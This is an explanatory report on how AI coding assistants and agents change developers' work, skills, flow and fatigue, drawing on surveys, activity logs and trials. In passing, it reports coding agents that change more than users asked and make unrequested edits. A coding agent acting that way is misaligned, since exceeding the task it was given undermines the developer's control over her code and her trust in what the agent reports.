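# How AI coding and writing tools change developers' skills and enjoyment of their work

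## The tools and how their effects are measured

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and explain software. Nearly all of them run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce either in response to a request. JetBrains, a company that sells programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used an AI agent at work at least once a week.

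Use on that scale raises the questions of whether developers enjoy their work more or less than before and whether they gain or lose skill. Both are hard to answer, partly because "AI tool" covers several quite different ways of working, and "enjoyment" and "skill" can each mean several things.

### One bug, three kinds of tool

Suppose an online shop lists its products ten to a page, and customers complain that the last page is sometimes empty. The cause is a line of code that divides the number of products by ten, drops the remainder and adds one to get the number of pages. This correctly gives three pages for 25 products, but it also gives three for 20, which leaves the third page blank.

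A developer using *code completion* has to find that line herself. She works out when the count goes wrong, deletes the old formula and starts typing a new one. The tool suggests the rest, and she accepts it with a keystroke or types over it. GitHub Copilot worked this way in its early years. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a controlled trial of Copilot, describes it as suggesting code and entire functions in real time.

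With a *chat assistant*, she pastes the function into a conversation, describes the complaint and gets back an explanation and a corrected line. The assistant does much of the diagnosis, but she still has to pick the right function to paste, copy the corrected line into the program and run it to see whether the empty page is gone.

A developer can give a *coding agent* just the complaint. The agent searches the project for the code that counts pages, edits the line, writes a test with 20 products, runs the test and tries again if it fails. The developer comes back to a finished change. The repaired shop looks the same whether she reads that change closely or hardly at all. In this report, *delegation* means handing over a whole task like this.

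The same product name can cover more than one of these types. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Copilot is one of the two most popular coding agents, so "used Copilot" can mean very different activities in a 2022 study and a 2026 study.

### The comparison with pair programming

GitHub advertised Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". The phrase refers to pair programming, a practice from the 1990s. *Is AI the better programming partner?* (2023) describes it as two people sharing one computer, with a "driver" who types and a "navigator" who plans, reviews and suggests alternatives. A meta-analysis of 15 studies of human pairs found that pairs finish sooner and produce better software than one person alone, but spend more working hours in total. The benefit shrinks as the programmers become more expert.

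Welter, Schneider and colleagues summarise that meta-analysis in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) and test how far the comparison goes. They gave 19 people the same programming problem, some working in pairs without AI and the others alone with Copilot. They divided the conversations into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and recorded how each one ended. Successful episodes were about equally frequent in both settings. Copilot even gave developers useful reminders, for example about a missing command to save changes to a database.

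The episodes counted as "successful" include both those in which the developer understood the point and those in which she took it on trust. The developers also scrutinized Copilot's suggestions less than a human partner's, so similar counts of successful episodes do not establish similar understanding. They used an early version of Copilot, which ran on a model called Codex.

Like a human partner in pair programming, an AI tool offers suggestions and catches some mistakes. But the team can learn less from working with it, because only one person can come away knowing the code better, rather than two.

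### What "enjoyment" and "skill" can mean

Liking a tool, enjoying a task and being satisfied with a job are separate things. A developer may like the agent that fixed the page count, miss solving that small puzzle herself, and be unhappy in her job because of layoffs. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% of respondents held a favourable view of using AI tools at work, but 33% were not happy at work and only 22% were happy. Neither question measured whether respondents still enjoyed programming itself.

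Researchers also need to distinguish three things when they measure skill. *Performance with help* is what a developer can do with the tool, such as getting the shop to work. *Skill formation* is learning, such as becoming able to spot the same mistake in another program. *Skill atrophy* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. An example would be a developer who fixed such bugs for ten years but can no longer do so after two years of delegating them. A fast fix with an agent is evidence only of performance with help. To measure skill formation or atrophy, a researcher has to take the tool away and test the person, as one experiment did with developers who had just used an assistant to learn Trio, a Python library.

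### What each kind of evidence can show

*Open surveys* are large and quick, and they are the main source on how many developers use which tools. The best known is run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its respondents choose to take part, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the invitation, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. Even tens of thousands of answers are therefore not a random sample. Many respondents also skip questions. Only 14,428 of the 30,903 responses in 2026 include an answer on attitudes to AI. JetBrains sets quotas by region for its survey and reweights the answers by employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products. This corrects for those traits, but not for AI enthusiasts being more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI.

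Question wording matters at least as much as sampling. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents "highly" or "somewhat" trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026 Stack Overflow offered new answers, including "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which 48% chose. Stack Overflow adds up all the conditional answers, reports that 87% have some level of trust, and calls this a huge increase. But a careful developer could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been counted in the 87% a year later without changing her mind.

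*Repeated surveys of the same people* avoid one of these problems, since a change in the answers cannot come from a change in who is answering, but some people drop out between rounds. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports on a survey that received 29 valid responses in early 2025 and 11 a year later, when the researchers returned to two of the original three companies. In samples this small, a few people can shift every average.

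*Activity logs* record what people do whether or not they notice it. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 800 users of JetBrains' code editors, covering October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used the built-in AI assistant every month since April 2024, and half had never used it. The number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among the AI users and by 75 among the others. Monthly deletions grew by 102 each month among the AI users and by about 8 among the others. In a survey of 62 developers who used AI, however, half believed that the tools had not changed how often they edited their code.

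These results don't show that developers misjudge themselves, because the 62 were a separate sample and nobody compared any person's answer with that person's log. The logs also don't show that AI caused the extra deleting. People who take up a new assistant may differ from people who don't, and some of the "non-users" may well have had ChatGPT open in a browser. Above all, a count of keystrokes doesn't measure what a person understood or enjoyed.

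*Randomized trials* deal with the problem of cause. If chance decides who gets the tool, or which tasks, then a difference in outcome larger than chance would produce must come from the tool. Two numbers recur in reports of trials:

- The *effect size* Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 large.
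- The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect.

Trials are usually less realistic than everyday work. In the 2023 Copilot trial, programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could. This task was unlike most paid programming and probably similar to much of the model's training data.

*Interviews and first-person accounts* record developers' reasons, which the methods above don't capture well. About half of the 62 developers surveyed alongside the JetBrains logs thought AI had improved their code. One developer, interviewed afterwards, described a reaction that a rating scale would have missed: "If something was done by AI, I'm actually more paranoid about it." Such accounts are good evidence that an experience exists but poor evidence of how common it is, especially when the writer volunteered it in public.

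### Why self-reports need care: METR's 2025 trial

The best-known warning about developers' own estimates comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. Their projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and they had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

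The outcome was the relative change in time per task:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, after adjusting for their difficulty. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a job that takes two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 96. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the whole confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, is far from a 20% saving.

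The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the results (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they could tell a long job from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of the tool. To judge that, a person must compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken otherwise, which she never observes. The times in the trial were also self-reported, but developers recorded them task by task, which is much easier to get right than a general impression at the end, and the researchers had screen recordings to check them against.

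Developers who work more slowly with AI may report that it made them faster because the work felt easier. When using AI, developers in the recordings spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, reviewing output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers gave up speed for ease, so this explanation remains a conjecture, but it is an important one for any study of enjoyment.

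The slowdown is specific to the study's setting. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the tools, whose output developers accepted less than 44% of the time. The result also does not measure the effect of today's tools. METR (2026) thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, though its new estimate is unreliable because so many developers refused to work without AI. The study still gives reason for caution about self-reports, since skilled developers misjudged even the direction of the effect of a tool they had just used.

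### How many developers use the tools now

The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Since then, the larger change has been the move to agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports on a short "pulse" survey of about 1,100 people in April 2026. It found that 37% used agents at work daily, compared with 14% in the 2025 annual survey, and 59% used them at least occasionally, compared with 31%.

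The jump was large, but its exact size is doubtful because the two samples differ and nearly 32,000 people had answered the 2025 question. JetBrains found that the share of professional developers using one agent, Claude Code, rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in the middle of the year.

The newest figures for daily use look contradictory until one sees whom each percentage covers.

| Survey | Who is counted | Tools | Daily users |
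|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual, 2025 | All who answered | Agents | 14% |
| Stack Overflow, pulse, April 2026 | All who answered | Agents | 37% |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Professional developers, weighted | Agents | 68% |
| Stack Overflow, annual, 2026 | Only people who use these tools | Coding assistants and agents | 73% |

The 73% excludes people who use no such tool, so it doesn't show growth from 37%. The mix of jobs explains little of the gap between 37% and 68%, because although the pulse survey included students and executives, daily use was only 40% even among its full-stack developers. Different samples, a few months of fast adoption and different definitions of an agent probably explain the rest. In the 2026 annual survey, a third of daily AI users spent four or more hours a day with the tools.

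For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked the same 15,000 developers how much of their code came from agents. On average, they attributed about 47% of the previous month's code to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves without any. These averages add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges, whose midpoints JetBrains averaged, and because people don't estimate such shares accurately. The spread is more informative than the averages. Around 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents, and one in five wrote no code without AI, while C and C++ programmers wrote 38% of theirs without it.

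Research lags well behind these habits. The study of JetBrains logs appeared at a conference in April 2026, but its data stop in October 2024. The pair programming experiment, published in 2025, used a version of Copilot that still ran on Codex. Most published studies of skill and enjoyment used tools much weaker than those of late 2026, and many observed people completing lines or chatting rather than delegating whole tasks. Findings about speed become outdated fastest, while findings about learning may last longer because they concern people as much as software. Still, it is hard to guess whether older studies make the effects on learning look better or worse than they are with current tools, because a tool that makes fewer mistakes wastes less of a developer's time but also gives her fewer reasons to read what it wrote.

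## How the working day changes: less writing, more directing and checking

A developer who asks an agent to fix the empty last page of her online shop still has to explain the problem, wait, read the change and decide whether to keep it. She writes very little code, and whether she enjoys the work or learns from it depends on what she does instead.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers about this in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They received 158 usable responses in the first round and 101 in the second, and 95 people took part in both. They recruited a convenience sample through their own networks, online communities and nine companies that agreed to forward the invitation, and over 40% of the participants lived in New Zealand. All participants were using AI assistants at the time, so the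 sample leaves out people who had tried the tools and given up. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common tools, so the answers mostly concern code completion and chat rather than agents.

### Less time writing code

Participants rated how much time they felt they spent on six tasks when using AI, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). These are the averages for the 88 people whom Vella and Blincoe could compare across both rounds:

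| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (tidying existing code) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

In the second round, 82% of all respondents reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. When the study began in October, 80% had already reported spending less. No single task changed significantly between the rounds after Vella and Blincoe adjusted for running six tests.

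They did find a change in the balance between two groups of tasks, creation and verification:

$$\text{balance} = \frac{\text{reviewing} + \text{testing} + \text{debugging}}{3} - \frac{\text{designing} + \text{writing} + \text{refactoring}}{3}$$

This score rose significantly, from 0.26 to 0.53 (adjusted *p* = 0.006). Neither creation nor verification changed significantly on its own, but the score adds the small fall in creation (0.11) to the small rise in verification (0.16). Taking a difference also cancels out any habit of ticking "less" for everything.

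Vella and Blincoe call this a "creation-to-verification shift", but in April 2025 their participants did not feel, on the whole, that they reviewed, tested and debugged more than they would have without AI. The average rating for these verification tasks was 2.92, just under the midpoint. Participants felt that AI had cut their writing a lot and their checking hardly at all. Checking would then fill a larger share of the day without taking more hours, though ratings like "much less" don't measure the hours spent on either.

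### Supervisory engineering work

In both rounds, 69% of participants felt that they spent less time on the six tasks overall. Some of that may simply be time saved. But their written answers also described work that the list had no place for, and Vella and Blincoe propose the name *supervisory engineering work* for it. They divide it into three parts, which the shop's page count can illustrate:

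- *Directing* is telling the tool what to do. The developer describes the empty page, points to the part of the program that lists products, and adds that a shop with nothing to sell should still show one page. If the tool misses the point, she tries again.
- *Evaluating* is reading the output and deciding what to accept, change or throw away. She sees that the formula is now right but that the tool has also altered the order of the products, which nobody asked for.
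- *Correcting* is fixing errors and fitting the output into the existing code. She restores the old order and renames a variable to match the rest of the project.

Directing and checking an AI assistant involves more than ordinary code review. A reviewer judges a colleague's finished change, whereas a developer using an assistant directs it before there is any code to judge and evaluates its output while still writing. One participant asked an assistant to "track the width of this react component", which didn't work, and then got a good result by naming the exact mechanism to use. A developer who spends a morning rewording requests this way might not count it as designing, writing or reviewing on a questionnaire.

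Vella and Blincoe stress that this is an interpretation. They drew the category from open-ended answers and did not ask how long anyone spent on each part. Two surveys from the summer of 2026, when agents were common, give the interpretation some support.

Directing a coding agent appears to continue after it starts work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. They found that 57% of users watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Users mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they wanted (51%). Only 34% stepped in to stop a risky command.

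In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 412 JetBrains employees. Of the 67 who gave a usable answer when asked what had made them lose time with AI, 49% named wrong or poor output, 21% named prompting and steering, and 18% named checking. In 89% of technical employees' reports on the company's two coding agents, they had used the agent that week for something other than coding, such as analysing data, brainstorming, research or planning. Part of the time that developers no longer spend writing code may therefore go into these activities, which Vella and Blincoe's six tasks don't cover either.

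Besides checking an agent's code, a developer has to judge the actions it asks permission to take, such as deleting files, installing software or reading a file of passwords. Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed code carefully were not necessarily careful with these requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some of those approvals were surely sensible, since many actions are harmless.

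### Feedback, cognitive load and flow

Vella and Blincoe also asked how AI affected three aspects of *developer experience*, or how the work feels to the person doing it. *Feedback loops* are how quickly and effectively a developer gets and acts on information about her work. *Cognitive load* is the mental effort the work demands. *Flow* is the ability to concentrate without interruption. Participants rated AI's effect on each from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), so a high score for cognitive load means AI made the mental effort easier to bear.

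| Aspect | October 2024 | April 2025 | Adjusted *p* | Rating went up | Rating went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | 3.73 | 3.95 | 0.038 | 33% | 18% |
| Cognitive load | 3.74 | 3.60 | 0.195 | 19% | 29% |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | 0.195 | 27% | 35% |

Meanwhile, 84% of respondents said in each round that AI had improved their productivity. Vella and Blincoe call the combination a "productivity-experience paradox" because developers keep feeling productive while their experience of the work gets worse.

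The averages are weak evidence for the second half of that claim. All three ratings stayed clearly above the midpoint of 3, so the typical participant still thought in April 2025 that AI improved her experience. The only change that chance does not easily explain is an improvement in one of the ratings. Cognitive load and flow may well have worsened, but with 94 people, a real decline of this size is hard to distinguish from chance. Participants' standard of comparison may also have shifted, because they were comparing work with AI to work without it, and after six more months of daily use their memory of working without it was older.

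The individual answers give better evidence of erosion. The share of participants who rated at least one of the three aspects as worse with AI rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to 25. Flow was the main complaint, and the number of people reporting worse flow rose from about 7 to about 19. Vella and Blincoe do not report a significance test for this change, and a count of people with "at least one" bad rating goes up whenever opinions spread out, even if the average doesn't change. Opinions on flow did spread out, with the standard deviation of the ratings growing from 0.84 to 1.01. Developers' experiences seem to have diverged, with a growing minority finding that the tools broke their concentration. One developer reported being less "in the zone" because "I now find myself switching context more often" while the tool produces code.

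It's also unclear why the two halves should make a paradox. The word assumes that experience and productivity normally go together, as research before AI had found. In this study, people with better flow still tended to report higher productivity, but the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.20 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People whose experience worsened did not report a matching loss of productivity. A plausible reason is that developers used to need long stretches of concentration to produce much code, and now need them less because the tool keeps producing code while they are distracted. If so, a developer can feel both productive and scattered without contradiction. The pattern would still matter, because a company that tracks only output would not notice that some of its developers were having a worse time.

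### What the logs add

These findings all rely on people's impressions of how they spent their time. The longitudinal study by Sergeyuk and colleagues offers a check because it used JetBrains logs. Besides the typing and deleting described earlier, the researchers counted three other actions each month: starting a debugging session (a rough proxy for code quality), pasting text copied from outside the editor (for reuse of outside code), and returning to the editor from another window (for context switching).

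| What the researchers counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | What 62 surveyed AI users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging sessions | No clear change | −0.46 | Code quality: 48% better, 10% worse |
| Pastes from outside | +1 | +0.4 | Use of outside code: 37% more, 19% less |
| Returns from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | Context switching: 26% more, 21% less, 53% no change |

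The last row bears most directly on flow. The gap in monthly window switches between AI users and non-users grows by 14 each month, so after two years it is more than 300 a month, or about 15 per working day. Yet most of the surveyed developers had noticed no change in their switching, and the rest were almost evenly split on whether AI had increased or reduced it. As with the deleting, the survey and the logs covered different people. Still, a person might feel a few extra switches a day as a vague loss of concentration without knowing the cause. Counting returns to the editor is also a crude measure, because it treats a look at an AI chat and a look at a football score alike, and the researchers can't say why switching fell among non-users.

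The logs fit less well with the idea that developers write less. More than half of the surveyed developers (56.5%) said that AI had reduced the time they spent coding, as did Vella and Blincoe's participants, but the AI users in the logs typed more and more over time. Both findings can be true, since a person may type more characters in less time or use the time saved to take on more work. No study has measured both coding time and impressions of it for the same developers, so the reduction is a very common perception that has yet to be confirmed by measurement.

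### Checking what other people's tools produce

In most teams, developers submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues review before it joins the main program. If AI helps developers make more proposals, their colleagues have more to review.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this effect in Microsoft's open-source projects between July 2020 and July 2022. The first, restricted version of Copilot, launched in June 2021, officially supported only five languages, including Python and JavaScript, so they compared how activity changed after the launch among contributors using those languages and those using others, such as Java and C++. After the launch, the core contributors (the quarter who had been most active before it) reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer code contributions,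 while the least active contributors made 43.5% more. Proposed code also needed slightly more rework before it could be merged. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people submit more code and left the experts to check it.

The direction of Xu and colleagues' results matches what Vella and Blincoe's participants said about their own work, but the evidence is weaker than the exact percentages suggest. Xu and colleagues knew who worked in a language Copilot supported, but not who used Copilot. In their main model, the increase in reviewing is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Part of the 19% drop in code may also be unrelated to Copilot. People selected for being unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, whatever tools they have, and unusually inactive people tend to do more. The main model allows for a time trend shared by all contributors,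 but not for a separate one among the core group. The tendency for busy people to slow down can't easily explain the rise in reviewing, since it would make the core group review less.

A more recent case shows AI putting more strain on reviewers than early Copilot did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each had about twice as many to review.

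The median reviewer roughly doubled the number of pull requests they approved without comment, but still commented on only about three a month. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share checked by an automated AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so software quality didn't obviously suffer, though He and colleagues call that a coarse measure. The company also had an unlimited AI budget and a public target, and they regard it as closer to an upper bound than to an average. Still, it suggests one reason why Vella and Blincoe's ratings for reviewing rose so little, which is that people can give each pull request less attention when there are more to review.

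Reviewers' accounts help explain why the extra work grates. Baltes, Cheong and Treude analysed 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News for *"An Endless Stream of AI Slop"* (2026). One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. A developer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", because the colleague who submitted it had apparently not read it. The researchers found the discussions by searching for "AI slop", so the posts come mostly from people with complaints and don't show how common the experience is.

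In the JetBrains survey, which covered one company, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than others to have dealt with such material (73% against 50%). This is a nuisance but a small part of the average working week, and some of the material may not have been AI-generated.

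### Several agents at once

An agent takes minutes to do a task that used to take hours, so the developer has many short waits. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a 2026 study of these "micro-waits", describes why they are hard to use. People waiting for an agent said they never quite left the task, because the agent might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. They kept part of their attention on it while trying to do something else. This differs from the usual account of an interruption, in which a person leaves one task for another and then finds it hard to resume the first.

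While one agent works, many developers start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research division who regularly did this for their paper *ParallelPilot*. The interviewees estimated that, on average, they spent 45% of their coding time with several AI sessions running, 49% with one and 6% with none. Eight of the 14 usually ran three at once, and the most anyone had run on their own machine was eight. One interviewee, who ran five or six, recalled the old joke about programmers idling while their code compiles, but was now "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it.

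The interviewees tried to keep up using extra monitors, written logs and home-made dashboards, but found these improvised methods brittle and exhausting. They overlooked agents that had stopped to ask for something, forgot which window belonged to which task, and struggled to resume tasks after an interruption. Long and colleagues had recruited these enthusiasts, half of them doctoral interns, for their experience with parallel agents. Less practised developers are unlikely to keep track any better, but the interviews can't show how many developers work this way.

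Long and colleagues then built a tool to ease the burden. It helps the developer plan which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log for each agent and shows which one needs attention. They had 16 people do comparable sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, participants completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, handled about one more agent at their busiest moment, and reported less switching and less effort to keep track. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at steering an agent that had gone wrong. The tool can show when an agent has finished, but the developer still has to read the result to judge its quality.

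In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks agreed more strongly that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (a correlation of 0.34) and that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). They were also somewhat more likely to say that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand (0.24). These correlations are weak to moderate, and it is unclear whether dividing their attention makes developers dissatisfied or whether developers who are already dissatisfied find it more demanding.

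### What earlier automation did to its supervisors

Psychologists and engineers studied people who supervise machines long before machines wrote code. Vella and Blincoe trace their term to Sheridan and Verplank, who used "supervisory control" in their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It describes a person directing and monitoring a system that acts by itself between interventions. Later researchers found that such automation removes some work and changes the work that is left.

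Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for the cases that the machine can't handle, which are often the hardest ones. Vella and Blincoe quote her description of the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible". As Wu and colleagues note, she also saw that a more reliable system makes this worse in one respect, since its supervisor gets less practice at catching the failures that remain. (Whether developers lose skills in this way is a question for a later section.)

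Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in an experiment, which Vella and Blincoe summarise. People who had been working with an automated decision aid were slower to take over when it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people watching the aid work on a problem instead of working on it themselves. The aid also did not reduce the workload that participants reported.

Vella and Blincoe see three differences between those operators and developers. A control-room operator can compare a reading with a target value, but a developer has no such target and must judge each piece of code on its merits. Developers also decide with each prompt what to hand over to the AI, whereas a designer had fixed the division of labour for operators. Finally, supervising an AI assistant is active work, while much of the older research blamed the harm on passive watching.

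This last difference held well for the completion and chat tools of 2024, which did nothing until the developer typed again, but less well for an agent that works alone for half an hour. So far, developers who fill the gaps with more agents don't seem to have ended up in Bainbridge's boring job. They complain of too many demands on their attention. Those demands could cause the same slow reaction, because people also monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as Wu and colleagues point out from earlier research on automation.

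### Fatigue and longer hours

Developers can find supervising agents demanding and still say that agents lighten their work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload and 72% that agents had reduced the mental effort of their tasks. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervising activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the respondents reported both this and a lighter workload. The activity most often rated this way was making sense of code the developer had not produced (59%), followed by keeping up with changes across several files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the output was right and finished (57%).

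These answers are compatible if agents remove a lot of easy work and leave a smaller amount of hard work. Fixing the page count by hand takes a few minutes of real thought, spread among easier activities such as typing, renaming things and waiting for a test to run. Supervising three agents that fix three such bugs is mostly thought. An hour of supervising could be more tiring even if the day's tasks take less effort overall. One respondent wrote that the shift from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". No study has yet measured this directly, for example by testing developers' alertness at the end of days with and without agents. The ratings also don't show how often people did each activity, and a very demanding task won't wear anyone out if it comes up only once a week.

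At JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, 51% of the technical employees who used agents said that agents had lowered their cognitive load, and 31% said they had raised it. Those who saved the most time were hardly more likely than others to report a lighter load. The correlation between hours saved and cognitive load was only 0.11, compared with 0.57 between hours saved and overall productivity. One employee wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Vella and Blincoe found a similar pattern with earlier tools. The JetBrains evidence is firmer in one respect, because the 31%, though a minority, reported a higher load directly rather than leaving it to be inferred from a small change in an average.

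There is modest evidence that developers also work longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month over the period, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Across a much wider range of projects, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that 37.2% of code contributions involving AI fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other contributions, with no consistent difference at weekends. A gap that small could come from differences in who uses AI and on what kind of project. The increase at the company is larger, but it coincided with pressure from management to double output. Part of it may also come from how activity is measured. Each pull request adds a timestamp, so a developer who submits twice as many will appear active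 on more days and at more odd hours even if she works no longer than before.

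## What developers delegate and what they keep for themselves

Supervising an agent takes effort, so delegating a task is not always worth it. Many times a day, developers choose between giving a task to the tool and doing it themselves. Some of their reasons are practical, such as how easily they can check the result, how much damage a mistake would do, and how well they know the code. They also have personal reasons, such as whether the task bores them, whether they have to answer for it, and whether they see it as the part of the job that makes them a developer. Better tools weaken the practical reasons for keeping a task, so developers would probably delegate nearly everything eventually if those were the only reasons. Researchers disagree about how much the personal reasons will continue to matter.

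### Tasks that are easy to describe and check

Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. They went through the survey answers and counted how many people described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent. These are some of the counts:

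| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
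| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

The researchers inferred these judgments from free text, and they counted a respondent for or against a task only if the respondent mentioned it. They recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. That makes the lower half of the table more informative, because even people who liked agents kept complex and risky work away from them.

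The "vibe" in the title refers to *vibe coding*, which means trusting the AI's code without carefully reviewing it. None of the 13 observed developers worked quite like that. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine worked on tasks in their own field and reviewed every change the agent made. Three others worked on tasks outside their field, let the agent lead, and did not always read its code. They judged the code by watching the agent's decisions and trying out the program.

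Familiarity with the code therefore affects how a developer checks the tool's work as well as what she delegates. Someone who doesn't know the code can still see whether the shop's last page is empty, but she may miss a fault that doesn't show on the screen.

Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described similar habits. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using its agent, Claude Code, in February and August (Anthropic, 2025). Employees had some reason to sound positive, because Anthropic sells the tool and the respondents were not anonymous (the first item on the form for Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name). This makes their accounts of what they don't delegate more believable than their estimates of how much Claude helps.

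The engineers handed over self-contained pieces of a project, code they would soon throw away, and work they could check quickly. One praised Claude "for everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They kept high-level design, decisions that depended on knowing the organisation, and very short jobs. One engineer rarely used Claude for anything that would take under ten minutes, and another found it quicker to do some jobs than to explain to Claude how the team's code worked.

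The developers differed on whether to use Claude for unfamiliar work. Some gave it simple tasks in areas they knew little about, because learning the area would have taken longer than the task. Others preferred to use it where they could recognise a bad answer. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", which a less experienced person might have accepted.

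More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, although on average they used Claude in about 60% of it. The 20% figure is imprecise because respondents chose from five bands, the lowest of which was 0–20%, so someone who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as someone who could delegate a fifth. They also had to decide for themselves whether a task still counted as "fully" delegated if they took a quick look at the result. Still, the gap between the two figures is large enough to show that most of their work with Claude was collaborative.

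### Dull tasks and enjoyable ones

Programmers also prefer to hand over what they don't like doing. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) summarises an earlier survey that asked 481 programmers about five activities. They most wanted to delegate writing tests and writing text such as documentation, which they enjoyed least. They were least willing to delegate building new features, which they enjoyed most. For each activity, programmers who enjoyed it more were less willing to delegate it, and the correlation was statistically significant for four of the five.

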